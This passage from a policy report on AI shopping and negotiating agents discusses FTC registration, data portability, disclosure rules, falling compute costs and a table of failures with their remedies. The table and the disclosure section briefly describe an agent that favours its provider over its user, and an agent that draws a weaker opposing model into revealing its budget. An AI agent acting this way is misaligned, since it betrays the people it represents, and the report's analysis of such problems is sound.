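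Registration has drawbacks. The draft gives the FTC 180 days to evaluate an agent, and a large company can wait that long more easily than a start-up can. Someone who runs an open model at home might not be able to register. The bill doesn't deal with agents that operate the user's own browser, like the Perplexity agent in the company's dispute with Amazon. In late July, the bill was before the Senate's commerce committee.

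People also need to be able to switch agents. Someone who has spent a year teaching Muse their tastes would have to start again with a rival. The British authority therefore wants people to be able to move their data, including an agent's memory of them, between providers.

### Disclosing who has which agent

People may not notice that they have the weaker agent. If a marketplace told them which model represented each side, they could switch agents, take over the negotiation or walk away.

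Full disclosure could also backfire. An agent that recognised an older model on the other side might ask it for its budget. Experiments by Godazgar and colleagues and by Bahmani suggest that some people would make worse offers to an opponent labelled as AI, or bargain less well against one with AI help.

It may be better to tell users when their agent leaves them at a disadvantage, without giving the other side any useful information. A provider could tell each user how the prices their agent gets compare with those other agents get, and which stores refused it.

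Websites have a better claim to some information about agents. Pattison and colleagues propose that agents identify themselves and the person who authorised them. Where a person could browse anonymously, the agent would have to prove only that someone had authorised it. Neither rule would reveal how well an agent bargains. They also propose that platforms disclose which agents they block and why. They think the FTC may already be able to act against platforms that block agents secretly, since hiding the blocks could mislead people choosing which service to pay for.

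### Whether falling prices will close the gap

All these rules take time, and cheaper agents might make some of them unnecessary. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1.30 in computing today would cost 10 cents in a year and less than one cent in two. Users don't always see such savings at once, though the entry price for Dots fell sharply within about two months.

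A cheap, reliable agent should close the gap for tasks with a fixed standard. If it can fill in a benefit form completely and correctly, a more expensive agent has little to add, and a neighbour's better agent doesn't make the form any less correct. Comparing phone contracts, cancelling subscriptions and checking bills for mistakes are similar.

In a contest, people need a better agent than their rivals have, and the rivals' agents improve too. If costs fall 13-fold a year, $20 buys what $200 bought about 11 months earlier. Someone who spends $20 a month then gets a better agent over time but stays about 11 months behind someone who spends $200. Cheaper computing also lets the wealthier person run more agents. In the Tullock model, both sides would respond to the lower price by buying 13 times as much computing, so their spending and their odds of winning would not change.

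Shahidi and colleagues see forces that could make using agents cheaper or more expensive. Software costs almost nothing to copy, which should keep agents cheap. But if an agent performs better with more computing power, people may pay more when more is at stake. A 1% better price on a $500,000 home is worth $5,000, so the buyer and the seller could each have reason to spend hundreds of dollars on computing, even if each calculation costs very little.

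Bargaining is somewhere between filling in a form and competing in a contest. If extra capability eventually stops improving the price an agent gets, being 11 months behind will matter less over time. The bargaining tests described earlier show some signs of this, but leading models still differed considerably in the share of the surplus they won. Falling AI prices also won't get a store to admit an agent or help a person say what they want.

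### Failures and possible remedies

| Failure | Remedy | Remaining problem or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cleverer agents gain by strategy | Strategy-proof auctions and matching | Unequal budgets; wishes that people can't express |
| Agents send too many requests | Fees, deposits and caps | Flat charges weigh on poorer users; caps require proof of identity |
| The fastest agent wins | Lotteries and anti-bot laws | Fake entries; no account of how much people want the prize |
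| Some people have no agent or a very weak one | Free or public baseline agent | Public cost; better agents still win contests |
| One side's agent bargains better | Same model for both sides | Different instructions and alternatives |
| Agent favours its provider | Duty of loyalty | Free agents become harder to finance; outsiders stay unprotected |
| Stores refuse agents | Open-access rules | Security risks and lost advertising income |
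| People don't know their agent is worse | Disclosure to the agent's own user | Knowing about a better agent doesn't make it affordable |
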